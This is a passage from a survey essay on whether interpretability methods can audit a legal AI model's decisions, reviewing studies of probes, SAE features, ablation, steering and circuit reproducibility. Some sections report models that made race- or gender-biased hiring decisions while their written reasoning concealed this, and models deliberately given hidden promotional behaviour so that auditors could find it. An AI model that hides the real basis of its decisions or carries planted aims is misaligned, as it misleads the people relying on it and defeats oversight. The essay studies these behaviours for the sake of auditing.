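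SAE features may be more exposed to the problem than probes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that looked like markers of reasoning and inserted a few words associated with them into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features activated, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They examined 248 of the remaining features and found counterexamples for every one, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but did not activate the feature. Their definition was strict, and a feature that responded to both reasoning and its usual phrases would have failed it. An auditor could run a similar test by adding "reverse engineering" to a passage about an unrelated contract and checking whether feature 20148 activates.

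Ma and colleagues also explain why sparsity might favour wording. A stock phrase pushes the activations in the same direction every time, while descriptions of an event vary. With the standard SAE loss, $\lambda = 2$ and features at right angles to one another, the best strength for a feature is the activation's component in that direction minus $\lambda/2 = 1$, or zero if the result would be negative. If the phrase contributes a component of 4 in one direction and the varied description contributes 1 in each of 16 directions, both have the same squared size, since $4^2 = 16 \times 1^2$. But the SAE keeps the phrase at a strength of 3 and drops the description. Real SAEs are more complicated, but Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for those that keep only the strongest features, the type Zhang and Ashley used for both Qwen models.

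The closest test in law concerns compliance with written rules. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a probe that predicted whether a scenario broke a given rule, with an AUC of 0.952 across 20 regulatory areas. When they deleted the rule from the text and refitted the probe, the AUC was 0.955, so the probe had learned to recognise scenarios that sound like violations, regardless of the rule.

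They then wrote 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios, in which each scenario broke one rule and complied with the other. Neither the rule nor the scenario was enough to determine the answer alone, and word-based classifiers scored exactly 0.5. The existing probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and the best probe fitted to the new examples reached 0.67. A language model that could reason step by step scored 0.849 on a sample of the task, so it was solvable. Nobody has run an equivalent test on the F25 readouts, and a similar result would be far below their current 0.95.

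A model may have a concept even if a probe for it scores poorly. In *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues deleted, swapped or reversed the rule and measured how far four models' activations moved along the direction that predicted compliance. The shift was only 13% to 23% of the usual reading. The models' verdicts rarely changed either, partly because many cases were easy to decide without the rule, and perhaps also because the prompt cut off each rule after 300 characters. But where deleting the rule had made a right answer wrong, swapping in an unrelated rule changed the verdict in at least 73% of cases. The models could respond to a rule when it mattered, so information about the rule may lie outside the direction that best predicts compliance.

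On this evidence, premise 3 holds only in a weak form. Activations predict whether a short, tidy passage expresses a legal factor, and a few features capture most of the predictive information. No one has yet shown that any of these features still tracks the legal fact when the wording changes.

### False alarms when a factor is rare

Even a readout that did follow the legal fact could mislead an auditor, because AUC does not depend on how common a factor is, and in use that frequency matters a great deal. Zhang and Ashley chose AUC partly because it is unaffected by frequency, since each factor was absent from most of their passages.

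Suppose a readout for F25 catches 95% of the passages that contain the factor and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99, close to the five-feature averages above. An auditor runs it on 10,000 passages from a tribunal's files, and 1% of them contain F25. The share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 9{,}900} = \frac{95}{590} \approx 16\%$$

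Five out of six alerts would be false. If the auditor raised the threshold until the readout flagged only 1% of the passages without the factor, there would be 99 false alarms. But the readout would then detect only about 83 of the 100 real instances, so more than half the alerts would still be false.

Running all 26 readouts together makes this worse. If each wrongly flags 5% of passages and their errors are independent, a passage with no factor in it sets off at least one alarm with probability

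$$1 - 0.95^{26} \approx 74\%$$

A lawyer looking for passages worth reading might accept these odds, because checking an alert takes a minute. But the odds are much too poor to support a finding that a particular statement expressed F25, or that the model treated it as if it did.

Long documents are also harder to audit this way. Zhang and Ashley averaged activations over passages of a few sentences. In a 1,000-token witness statement, a decisive 30-token sentence would make up only 3% of the average, so an auditor would have to split the document into short passages and score many more of them.

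### Neurons that matter for legal tasks

Other researchers have looked for legal knowledge in patterns broader than single factors. In *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations*, Ho (2024) compared Mistral 7B with two versions trained further on legal texts. If that training had taught the model lawyers' concepts, the model might have come to attend to a term such as "notice of retrenchment" as a unit. In the pattern Ho examined, the training changed attention to "notice" and "of" but not to the pieces of "retrenchment". The study used only seven passages, and attention only partly shows what a model computes.

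Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, searched seven open models for individual neurons that matter for legal questions. They used multiple-choice tests of Chinese law (LexEval), US law (CaseHOLD) and Swiss law (LEXam), with four other tests in mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation for comparison. Each neuron received an attribution score:

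$$A_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer $y$ for question $x$. The score estimates how much that probability would drop if the neuron's activation were zero. If a neuron's activation is 2 and each unit adds 0.03 to the probability, its score is 0.06. This is a linear estimate, so it can be inaccurate when the change is large or when thousands of neurons change together.

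The researchers averaged the scores over a set of training questions, took the top 0.5% of neurons for each test, and set them to zero while the model answered new questions. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | Unaltered | Top neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
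| Qwen3-14B, CaseHOLD | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, LEXam | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, LexEval | 28.5 | 0.4 | 51.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, CaseHOLD | 20.0 | 15.0 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LEXam | 35.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

The first row shows the pattern expected from a successful experiment, in which random ablation leaves accuracy almost unchanged. Onami and colleagues describe their results this way, but the other rows don't fit that description. Of the 21 combinations of model and legal test, random ablation raised accuracy in 13, often sharply, and lowered it in seven.

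Random damage should not triple a model's score on Swiss law. More likely, the unaltered model's score measured something other than legal ability, such as how often the model gave its answer in a form the marking could recognise. Gemma-4-E4B scored under 1% on the common-sense test before it was altered, although guessing between the two possible answers to each question would score about 50%. The baseline is too unreliable for the drop after ablation to measure lost legal ability.

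The collapse to nearly zero raises the same doubt. Each CaseHOLD question has five candidate answers, so a model that had lost all its legal knowledge but still answered would score about 20%. Qwen3-14B scored 0.2%, which suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers. Neurons that help the model produce any answer letter at all would get high attribution scores, because they also make the correct letter more likely.

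Some of the neurons seem specific to one test. All seven tests shared 2,055 of the top 5,570 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, 316 of 5,529 in Qwen3-8B, and none of 1,305 in GPT-OSS-20B. After the researchers set these shared neurons aside, ablating the rest mainly reduced performance on the test they came from.

The three legal tests also shared relatively many top neurons in five of the seven models. In three models, ablating the neurons for one country's test weakly tended to lower scores on the other two. Onami and colleagues take this as a sign of legal components that span jurisdictions. But in four models the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for the medicine and common-sense tests. Those tests are also multiple-choice, so the overlap could come from the format. Testing the models on legal questions in another format, or on long non-legal questions in the same format, would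 help show whether it does.

Even a clear result of this kind would be too coarse to help the pump manufacturer. A neuron that matters for exam questions in Chinese, US and Swiss law is unlikely to distinguish a rival who took a pump apart from one who only could have done so.

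## Whether a feature caused the answer

Premise 4 is that investigators can show that features matching legal concepts cause a model's outputs. Even an accurate reading of the activations cannot show this, so investigators have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

### Readable but unused

Imagine a model so small that its activation for the engineer's statement consists of two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the passage mentions reverse engineering and 0 if it doesn't. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if someone did it and −1 if someone merely could have. The later layers compute

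$$r = 2x_1 + 0x_2 - 1$$

and the model recommends dismissal whenever $r$ is above zero. The engineer's statement gives (1, −1), so $r = 1$ and the model recommends dismissal. A probe could read $x_2$ and tell "could have" from "did" every time, but the later layers multiply $x_2$ by zero. Ablating it leaves $r$ at 1. Ablating $x_1$ brings $r$ down to −1, and the recommendation changes.

Real models can have the same gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode, and that a flexible enough probe can succeed by fitting noise. Researchers guard against the second problem with control tasks, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. They give words random labels and check that the probe cannot learn these as well as the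 real ones. This kind of check does not solve the first problem, so *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho et al., 2026) provides an example from models that grade other models' work. It compared Gemma 3's ratings of news summaries with experts' ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For fluency, the model's ratings scored −0.42, worse than chance. A probe trained to predict the experts' ratings from the activations just before the model answered scored 0.58. Some of the probe's success may be due to summaries of the same articles appearing in both the training and test data. Still, the activations seem to have contained information about fluency that the model's ratings did not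 reflect.

An investigator may be able to read a concept in a model without being able to control it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could decode a term's broader category in all four models they tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they found only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that steering failed for a concept from behavioural economics in Gemma, even though the concept could be read.

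### Three ways to intervene

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show what a careful ablation involves. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual statements incorrectly, with "True" or "False", and examined a probe that other researchers had built to detect truthfulness. The experiment had four steps:

1. Rank 16,384 SAE features by how closely each one's direction lines up with the probe's.
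2. Rank the same features by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False".
3. Subtract a chosen group of features from the activation and let the remaining layers run.
4. Count the answers that flip, and check that the model still answers "True" or "False".

Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model gave valid answers throughout. Removing the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's reading, so an auditor who picked features by looking at the probe would have picked mostly the wrong ones.

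Of 90 flips in a sample of 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not rise, so the flips did not make the model honest. An auditor of the pump draft could similarly mistake a changed answer for an improvement. If ablating a feature made the model uphold every claim, the manufacturer's result would look corrected even though the model had become no better at reading files.

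*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) suggests a way to separate a feature's link to a concept from its link to the next word. Researchers first remove features linked only to the concept, which should lower the probe's score without changing the next word. They then remove features linked only to the next word, which should change that word without lowering the probe's score.

Steering needs a different control, which is a push of the same length in a random direction, because any large enough push will change a model's output. A convincing result also shows that strengthening the direction being tested produces the behaviour in cases that lacked it, and that weakening the direction removes the behaviour from cases that had it.

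Activation patching uses two inputs. The auditor runs the pump file in a version where the rival could have dismantled a pump and in a version where it did, and saves the activations from both. The auditor then reruns the second file, replacing its activation at one layer and one position with the activation from the first. If the draft now says "could have", the information that distinguishes the files passed through that point. To test a single direction $u$ of length 1, the auditor copies only the part of the difference that lies along it:

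$$x_B' = x_B + \big((x_A - x_B)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

In the two-number model, the files have activations (1, −1) and (1, 1). Copying $x_2$ from one file to the other doesn't change the answer, which correctly shows that the model ignores $x_2$.

| Method | What a change in the output suggests | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The output depended on the feature | Remove as many random features of similar strength |
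| Steering | The direction can move the output | Add a random direction of equal length |
| Patching | The difference between two files passes through that point | Copy from a file that differs only in something irrelevant |

All three methods also need a check on unrelated tasks, since a damaged model may stop making an error only because it has become worse at everything.

These methods have worked on well-defined properties. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes an experiment in which researchers altered how BERT, an older model, represented the boundaries of relative clauses. The effects suggested that BERT uses those boundaries to make verbs agree with their subjects. Legal facts are harder to isolate than grammatical ones, because changing who did what also changes what a sensible draft should discuss.

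### Neurons behind invented references

Anyone can check whether a cited source exists, which might make invented citations a good target for such tests. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for academic references on 50 computer science topics and checked 108,000 of them. They did not test citations to court cases. The models got author names wrong more often than any other detail. When asked for 15 references at a time, no model named the authors correctly in more than 14% of them.

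The researchers then trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B to detect errors in each part of a reference: title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference) and DOI (a permanent identifier). The probes had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the part they were trained on, but 0.46 to 0.59 on other parts, which is close to guessing. Probes transferred noticeably better between parts in a Mistral model, so this separation does not hold for all language models.

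For each part, Chen and colleagues also selected between 30 and 224 neurons, out of about 1.8 million, whose activity predicted errors. They suppressed these neurons by setting them to zero, or amplified them by multiplying their activations by four. Here are the percentages of references with the targeted part correct:

| Part | Unaltered | Selected neurons suppressed | Selected neurons amplified | Random neurons suppressed |
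|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Suppression improved titles and authors by about six points each, hardly affected DOIs, and made years and venues worse. Each condition requested only 100 references, so six points is about six references. Suppressing the selected neurons looks better when compared with suppressing random ones, but partly because suppressing random neurons did harm. A statistical test of this comparison gave $p = 0.062$. The test treated the five parts of a reference as the observations and dropped venue as a tie. With four observations, the smallest p-value it can produce is $(1/2)^4 = 0.0625$, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 however strong the effect was.

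Amplification had much larger effects, but they are hard to interpret. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, so it damaged the whole reference. The random control only suppressed neurons, and without a test that multiplies random neurons by four, we cannot tell how much of the damage was specific to the selected ones.

A case citation also has parts, such as the parties' names, court, year and page. If legal citations behaved like the academic ones in Qwen, a detector trained on invented case names might miss a wrong page number. The detector would need separate training and testing for each part, while a database search checks most of them at once.

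### Recall and truth

A more basic problem for a detector of false case law is that the activations it reads may not track truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned in training. A model may write that Barack Obama worked in Chicago, or that he was born there, because it strongly associates him with the city. On their account, both sentences come from the same process of recall, although the second is false.

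The researchers had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the last word of the prompt and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because the model had relied heavily on information it associated with the subject. They called the other errors unassociated.

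For Llama, the best probe separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUC of only 0.69. The probability that the model gave to its own answer did no better than chance on associated errors, with an AUC of 0.49. Training the model to decline to answer was also less effective for associated errors. It refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated errors, after training on that kind.

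The researchers acknowledge that part of this similarity follows from how they defined an associated error. But corrupting the activations at the subject's name and at the last word also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers, and the researchers didn't use those interventions to decide which errors counted as associated. A bigger limitation is that the study tested two small models on short factual sentences, not legal drafts.

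If the finding carries over, a detector would do best on an invented case between unknown parties. It would do worse on a famous decision cited for a rule the decision doesn't contain, or on a well-known precedent that a court has since overruled, because the model recalls those names easily. Lawyers also find these errors harder to spot.

An overall accuracy figure could hide the weakness. Suppose a detector had an AUC of 0.93 on the first kind of error and 0.69 on the second. Its overall AUC would be 0.81 if the test contained equal numbers of each, but a vendor could report 0.90 by making seven in every eight errors the easy kind:

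$$0.875 \times 0.93 + 0.125 \times 0.69 = 0.90$$

Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately and checking answers against outside sources. The error in the pump draft is of yet another type, because the model misreported a document it had been given and did not have to recall anything about the rival.

### Interventions on bias

The strongest causal evidence relevant to unequal treatment comes from hiring rather than law. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked when the prompt was simple. When the researchers added details such as a company description, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, models favoured Black and female applicants by up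 to 12 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

In four open models, Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race by subtracting the average activation for one group from the average for the other, and did the same for gender. They then moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction:

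$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

For example, if one group averages 6 along $u$ and the other averages 4, then $b = 5$. An activation at 6.5 moves down by 1.5, and one at 4 moves up by 1. Ablation would set both to zero, far from any value the model normally produces. This may be why ablation left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers in early trials, while the midpoint edit did not. The midpoint edit still lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 73.2% to 69.5%, though two of the other models lost less than half a point.

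The edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 points. It also worked when the model had to infer race from an applicant's college, although the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of invented scenarios. This is good evidence that something along those directions contributed to the gaps. The evidence would be stronger if the main results included an equal edit along random directions. Because the edit applied to every word in every layer, it does not show where race entered the decision.

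A court could use this kind of finding in a hiring discrimination case, but the pump manufacturer's complaint concerns its small size, and a company's size can legitimately affect what security measures the law requires. An edit that removed all information about size might therefore remove a relevant fact along with a bias.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran better-controlled tests on models used as graders. They added irrelevant remarks to answers, such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful", and measured the change in a score out of ten. Remarks about other reviewers' opinions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points. The researchers then looked for the direction in which each type of remark moved the activations.

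Adding that direction to an answer with no remark lowered its score, and subtracting it from an answer with a remark brought the score back near its original level. Random directions of equal length had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different type of remark had less than half the effect of the right one but more than twice the effect of a random one, so the types overlap somewhat. At least 93% of outputs stayed valid. A classifier using these directions also predicted unfair scores on three unfamiliar sets of questions with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

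This experiment resembles the clerk typing "this claim looks weak to me" into the tribunal's instructions. It suggests that an auditor could find a direction through which such a remark lowers the claimant's chances. But grading an answer out of ten is simpler than weighing a disputed file, and the internal tests used three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues found a direction that is sufficient to change the score, but they do not claim that the model normally uses it to reach one.

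*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* proposes a procedure closer to a full audit. An atlas is a set of features that researchers learn from several models together and label once. To audit a new model, they express its activations in terms of those features, then train a second, smaller SAE on the remainder and look there for behaviour that the reference models lack.

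The procedure is meant to link unequal treatment of groups to features, but its experiments tested other behaviours. In one, researchers trained two models to promote three odd causes, including an imaginary dessert brand. Suppressing the features they found reduced the promotion from 100% of answers to none. In another, they found features linked to how a Qwen model wrote about politics, and suppressing them cut the share of answers that emphasised law and order from 100% to 42%. Answers about mathematics, recipes and other unrelated subjects hardly changed. Researchers have proposed, but not yet run, an experiment in which they plant unequal treatment of a group and then try to find it.

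Suppressing the planted behaviour only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength that eliminated it during writing. An auditor who edited the activations only on the engineer's statement might therefore wrongly conclude that a feature was irrelevant. The controls for the planted behaviour were prompts on which the model never promoted anything, so the rate of promotion would have stayed at zero even if the edit had made the answers useless.

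### A causal audit of the pump draft

Suppose an auditor has white-box access to the tribunal's model and suspects that the commercial setting caused the error. Zhang and Ashley raised this possibility for reverse engineering, and the auditor can test it. The numbers in this audit are invented.

The auditor first writes down the hypothesis that a feature for rivalry between companies (K) causes many of the model's false findings of reverse engineering, and that lowering K would prevent them. This is more specific than saying K is "involved", so the results can contradict it.

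The auditor next uses 200 pairs of trade-secret files. In the "could" version of each file, an engineer says that a competent person could work out the method by taking the product apart. The "did" version adds a workshop record showing that the rival's staff did so. The auditor uses half the pairs to choose K and decide how far to lower it, then tests those choices, unchanged, on the other half. Because K's label alone doesn't justify choosing it, the auditor should also check that K responds to rivalry described in unfamiliar words and that a small change in K affects how likely the model is to write the false finding.

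The auditor lowers K to the level it usually has in files about parties who don't compete, both while the model reads the file and while it writes the draft. Reviewers who don't know which drafts come from the altered model record whether each one states that the rival reverse-engineered the product. The auditor then repeats the test with 20 randomly chosen features of similar strength, changing each by the same amount. The auditor also runs the unaltered model a second time to see how many drafts change without any change to the model.

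The decision rule has three conditions, and the hypothesis passes only if the results meet all of them:

- Lowering K prevents at least 15 more false findings than lowering any of the 20 control features.
- The model loses no more than 5 correct findings in the "did" files.
- Its score on unrelated legal questions falls by no more than 3 points.

If K were no different from the control features, it would have the largest of the 21 effects only about 5% of the time. The table shows three possible results.

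| | False findings in 100 "could" files | Correct findings in 100 "did" files | Unrelated legal questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 40 | 96 | 82% |
| Control feature with the largest effect | 34 | 95 | 81% |
| K lowered: hypothesis passes | 14 | 94 | 81% |
| K lowered: hypothesis fails | 39 | 95 | 82% |
| K lowered: model damaged | 12 | 41 | 60% |

In the passing result, lowering K prevents 26 false findings, 20 more than the best control, and the model still recognises reverse engineering when the file proves it. In the damaged result, almost all the false findings disappear, but so do most of the correct ones, so an auditor who tested only the "could" files would wrongly report a success.

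The failing result refutes the hypothesis. Suppose that lowering K corrected three drafts and introduced the error into two others. The estimated reduction, with a 95% margin of error, is

$$\frac{3 - 2}{100} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{3 + 2 - (3-2)^2/100}}{100} \approx 1 \pm 4.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

A reduction of 15 points is well outside that range. The auditor should then report that lowering K does not prevent the error, even if K was highly active on the manufacturer's file and has a persuasive label.

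### Backup mechanisms and partial causes

K could still influence the answer even if the test gave the failing result. Suppose the model writes the false finding whenever either K or a second feature, L, is strong, and L responds to familiar phrases about reverse engineering. When both are strong, either one is enough to produce the error, so the auditor would have to lower both to prevent it. The auditor could check for this by raising K in files where both features are weak, or by lowering features in pairs. But 50 candidate features make 1,225 pairs, and some would seem to prevent the error by chance, so the auditor would need to test any successful pair again on new files.

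The number of features in a group can also affect the result. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated larger and larger groups, the share of flipped answers rose until the group had about 96 features and then fell, because the later additions pushed the answer the other way. Trying many group sizes and reporting only the best one would exaggerate the effect, which is another reason to choose the group size before the test.

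Even when the hypothesis passes, K is only part of the explanation, because lowering it left 14 false findings that must have another cause. The test also doesn't show how K affects the draft. K might change how the model reads the engineer's statement, or it might make the model favour defendants in disputes between competitors, and these would need different repairs. Tracing the path from K to the words of the draft would require mapping a circuit and testing each link in it.

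The result from the 100 files is also an average, and the manufacturer wants to know whether K caused the error in its own case. To find out, the auditor would have to run that case's file many times with K at its normal level and many times with K lowered. If the false finding appeared in 45 of 50 normal runs and 44 of 50 altered ones, K would have had little effect on this claimant's draft, even though it caused errors in many others.

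## Whether two auditors would report the same finding

Suppose the pump manufacturer gets a hearing at which each side calls an expert with full access to the tribunal's model. The manufacturer's expert reports a circuit that runs from a feature for rivalry between companies to the words recommending dismissal. The vendor's expert reports a circuit that starts from the engineer's statement and contains nothing about rivalry. Both experts correctly followed published methods. Premise 5 is that independent auditors would agree on a finding, so the tribunal needs to know how often experts would disagree like this and whether the disagreement means that one of them is wrong.

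A finding is repeatable if an auditor gets it again with the same settings. It is robust if it also appears under other settings that a competent auditor could defend. It is unique if no other explanation fits the evidence equally well.

### The same settings with new examples

Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring the connections between a model's components on a set of example prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones. A new sample of prompts can change the scores and therefore the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) argues that a circuit is a statistical estimate and that researchers should routinely report how much it varies. The paper found that a component's measured effect varies widely between inputs and that common methods for finding circuits amplify this variation.

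Newer methods find more consistent circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed the scoring rule and compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts. The overlap between circuits, measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either, was at least as high as with the standard method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 97% between runs, but it tested models that classify images.

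An auditor may also be able to reproduce an intervention more reliably than the circuit it was built from. *CircuitSteer* (2026) rebuilt circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B from a second sample of examples. The connections overlapped by 58% for one behaviour and 77% for another, but the steering directions built from the circuits were almost the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction.

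### Seven choices and 15,840 analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much findings change when analysts choose different settings. The study used GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, on a task that interpretability researchers know well, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven settings, taking every option from published software.

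| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score the connections | 7 |
| What replaces the signal on a removed connection | 7 |
| How to corrupt the prompts used for comparison | 4 |
| Metric for judging the finished circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that decides the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed that picks the prompts | 5 |

One of the seven objectives crashed on this task, which left six. Only five of the seven replacement methods use corrupted prompts, so those two choices give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. The total is

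$$6 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 15{,}840$$

In 8,279 of these analyses no circuit met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. The statement says which layers contain most of the circuit and how widely it spreads through the model. Nine different statements came out, in these shares:

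| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.31% | 0.48% | 41.09% |
| Middle layers | 3.56% | 3.74% | 1.19% |
| Late layers | 28.48% | 8.69% | 6.47% |

The two commonest statements contradict each other, since one places the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. The chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is one minus the chance that they give the same statement:

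$$1 - (0.4109^2 + 0.2848^2 + 0.0869^2 + \dots + 0.0048^2) \approx 0.73$$

The exact counts give 73.2%, the figure Mahale reports. If all nine statements had been equally common, it would have been 88.9%.

When all analysts use the same metric, the disagreement falls to 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice leaves it above 70%, and fixing the random seed hardly changes it. In this study, analysts' decisions affected the disagreement far more than which prompts they happened to draw.

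### A criterion for filing a claim

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a company should be able to file such a statement. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs all the combinations and finds the share $\pi^*$ that gives the commonest statement. The company can file that statement at tolerance $\alpha$ if

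$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Mahale set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in advance, which require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The most common statement reached 41.1%, so it fails at all three. A much vaguer statement, which was written for people affected by a decision and had only two possible versions, reached 72.9% and also fails at all three.

Passing would not guarantee much agreement. If 80% of analyses gave one statement and 20% gave another, two random analyses would still disagree 32% of the time ($1 - (0.8^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.32$). The share also leaves out analyses that produce no circuit. If those were included, the most common statement would cover 3,107 of 15,840 analyses, or about 20%.

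The rule's main weakness is that the company draws up the list of settings. Citations stop the company from inventing a setting but not from leaving out an inconvenient one. In a dispute, the opposing expert would need the right to add to the list, and the two sides might then argue about the list instead of the circuit.

### Circuit size and the 73% figure

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, out of 32,491 in the model. Among circuits of equal size, disagreement falls to 27.5%, or 27.1% if the statement mentions only the layers. Disagreement among random circuits of matching size is 42.3%, so the discovered circuits contain information about the model.

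But 27% is an average, and disagreement varied widely with circuit size. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all produced the same statement, while disagreement among smaller ones ranged from 34% to 58%. An expert would find it hard to explain a circuit of 10,000 connections to a tribunal, and analysts disagree about the circuits that are small enough to explain.

The 73% figure may overstate how often careful experts would disagree. A third of the statements came from circuits with just 10 connections, and the smallest circuits got the task right only about half the time, roughly what guessing between two names would achieve. An expert who required a circuit to perform the task would exclude these. But even among circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections, disagreement was still 43% to 57%.

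The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not done so by August 2026, and no results seem to have appeared since. The study's circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, so the percentages do not measure how often auditors would disagree about SAE features.

### Two explanations that both work

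Two experts can also report different circuits because the model has more than one correct explanation. Consider a network that answers "yes" when exactly one of two facts is true. It could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is. Both methods always give the same answer, so nobody could tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

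Two auditors who examine the same model's internals may still report different findings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks and tested every possible circuit in them. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms also passed a strict causal test on the same network. In this test, researchers change an intermediate value and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

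Larger models show something similar. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents two explanations of the Mary and John task that both achieve perfect accuracy but overlap by only 4.1%.

Different circuits may perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but the connections specific to one frequency group also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

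If this were true of Mahale's circuits, the conflicting statements would describe one mechanism in different ways. Mahale tested this objection by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it stayed below 0.05 at every size. Circuits that guess would also score near zero, but the larger ones were up to 95% accurate and still made different mistakes. The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the inputs, while Mahale mostly varied the method. Experts who use the same method might therefore find circuits that look different but do the same thing, while experts who use different methods might find circuits that behave differently.

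*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests how often separate groups of neurons can each change a model's answer. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the character is Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question about who the main character is, and the model answered "Simba" instead. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and did the same for other questions and models.

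Copying all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across three small models. In 17 of those cases, either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough to change it. These 17 included 13 of the 15 cases in which the model had only weakly preferred its original answer, but only 4 of the 13 in which its preference had been stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weaker and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds in law, rival explanations would be most common in close cases, where the losing party has the most reason to ask what decided the result.

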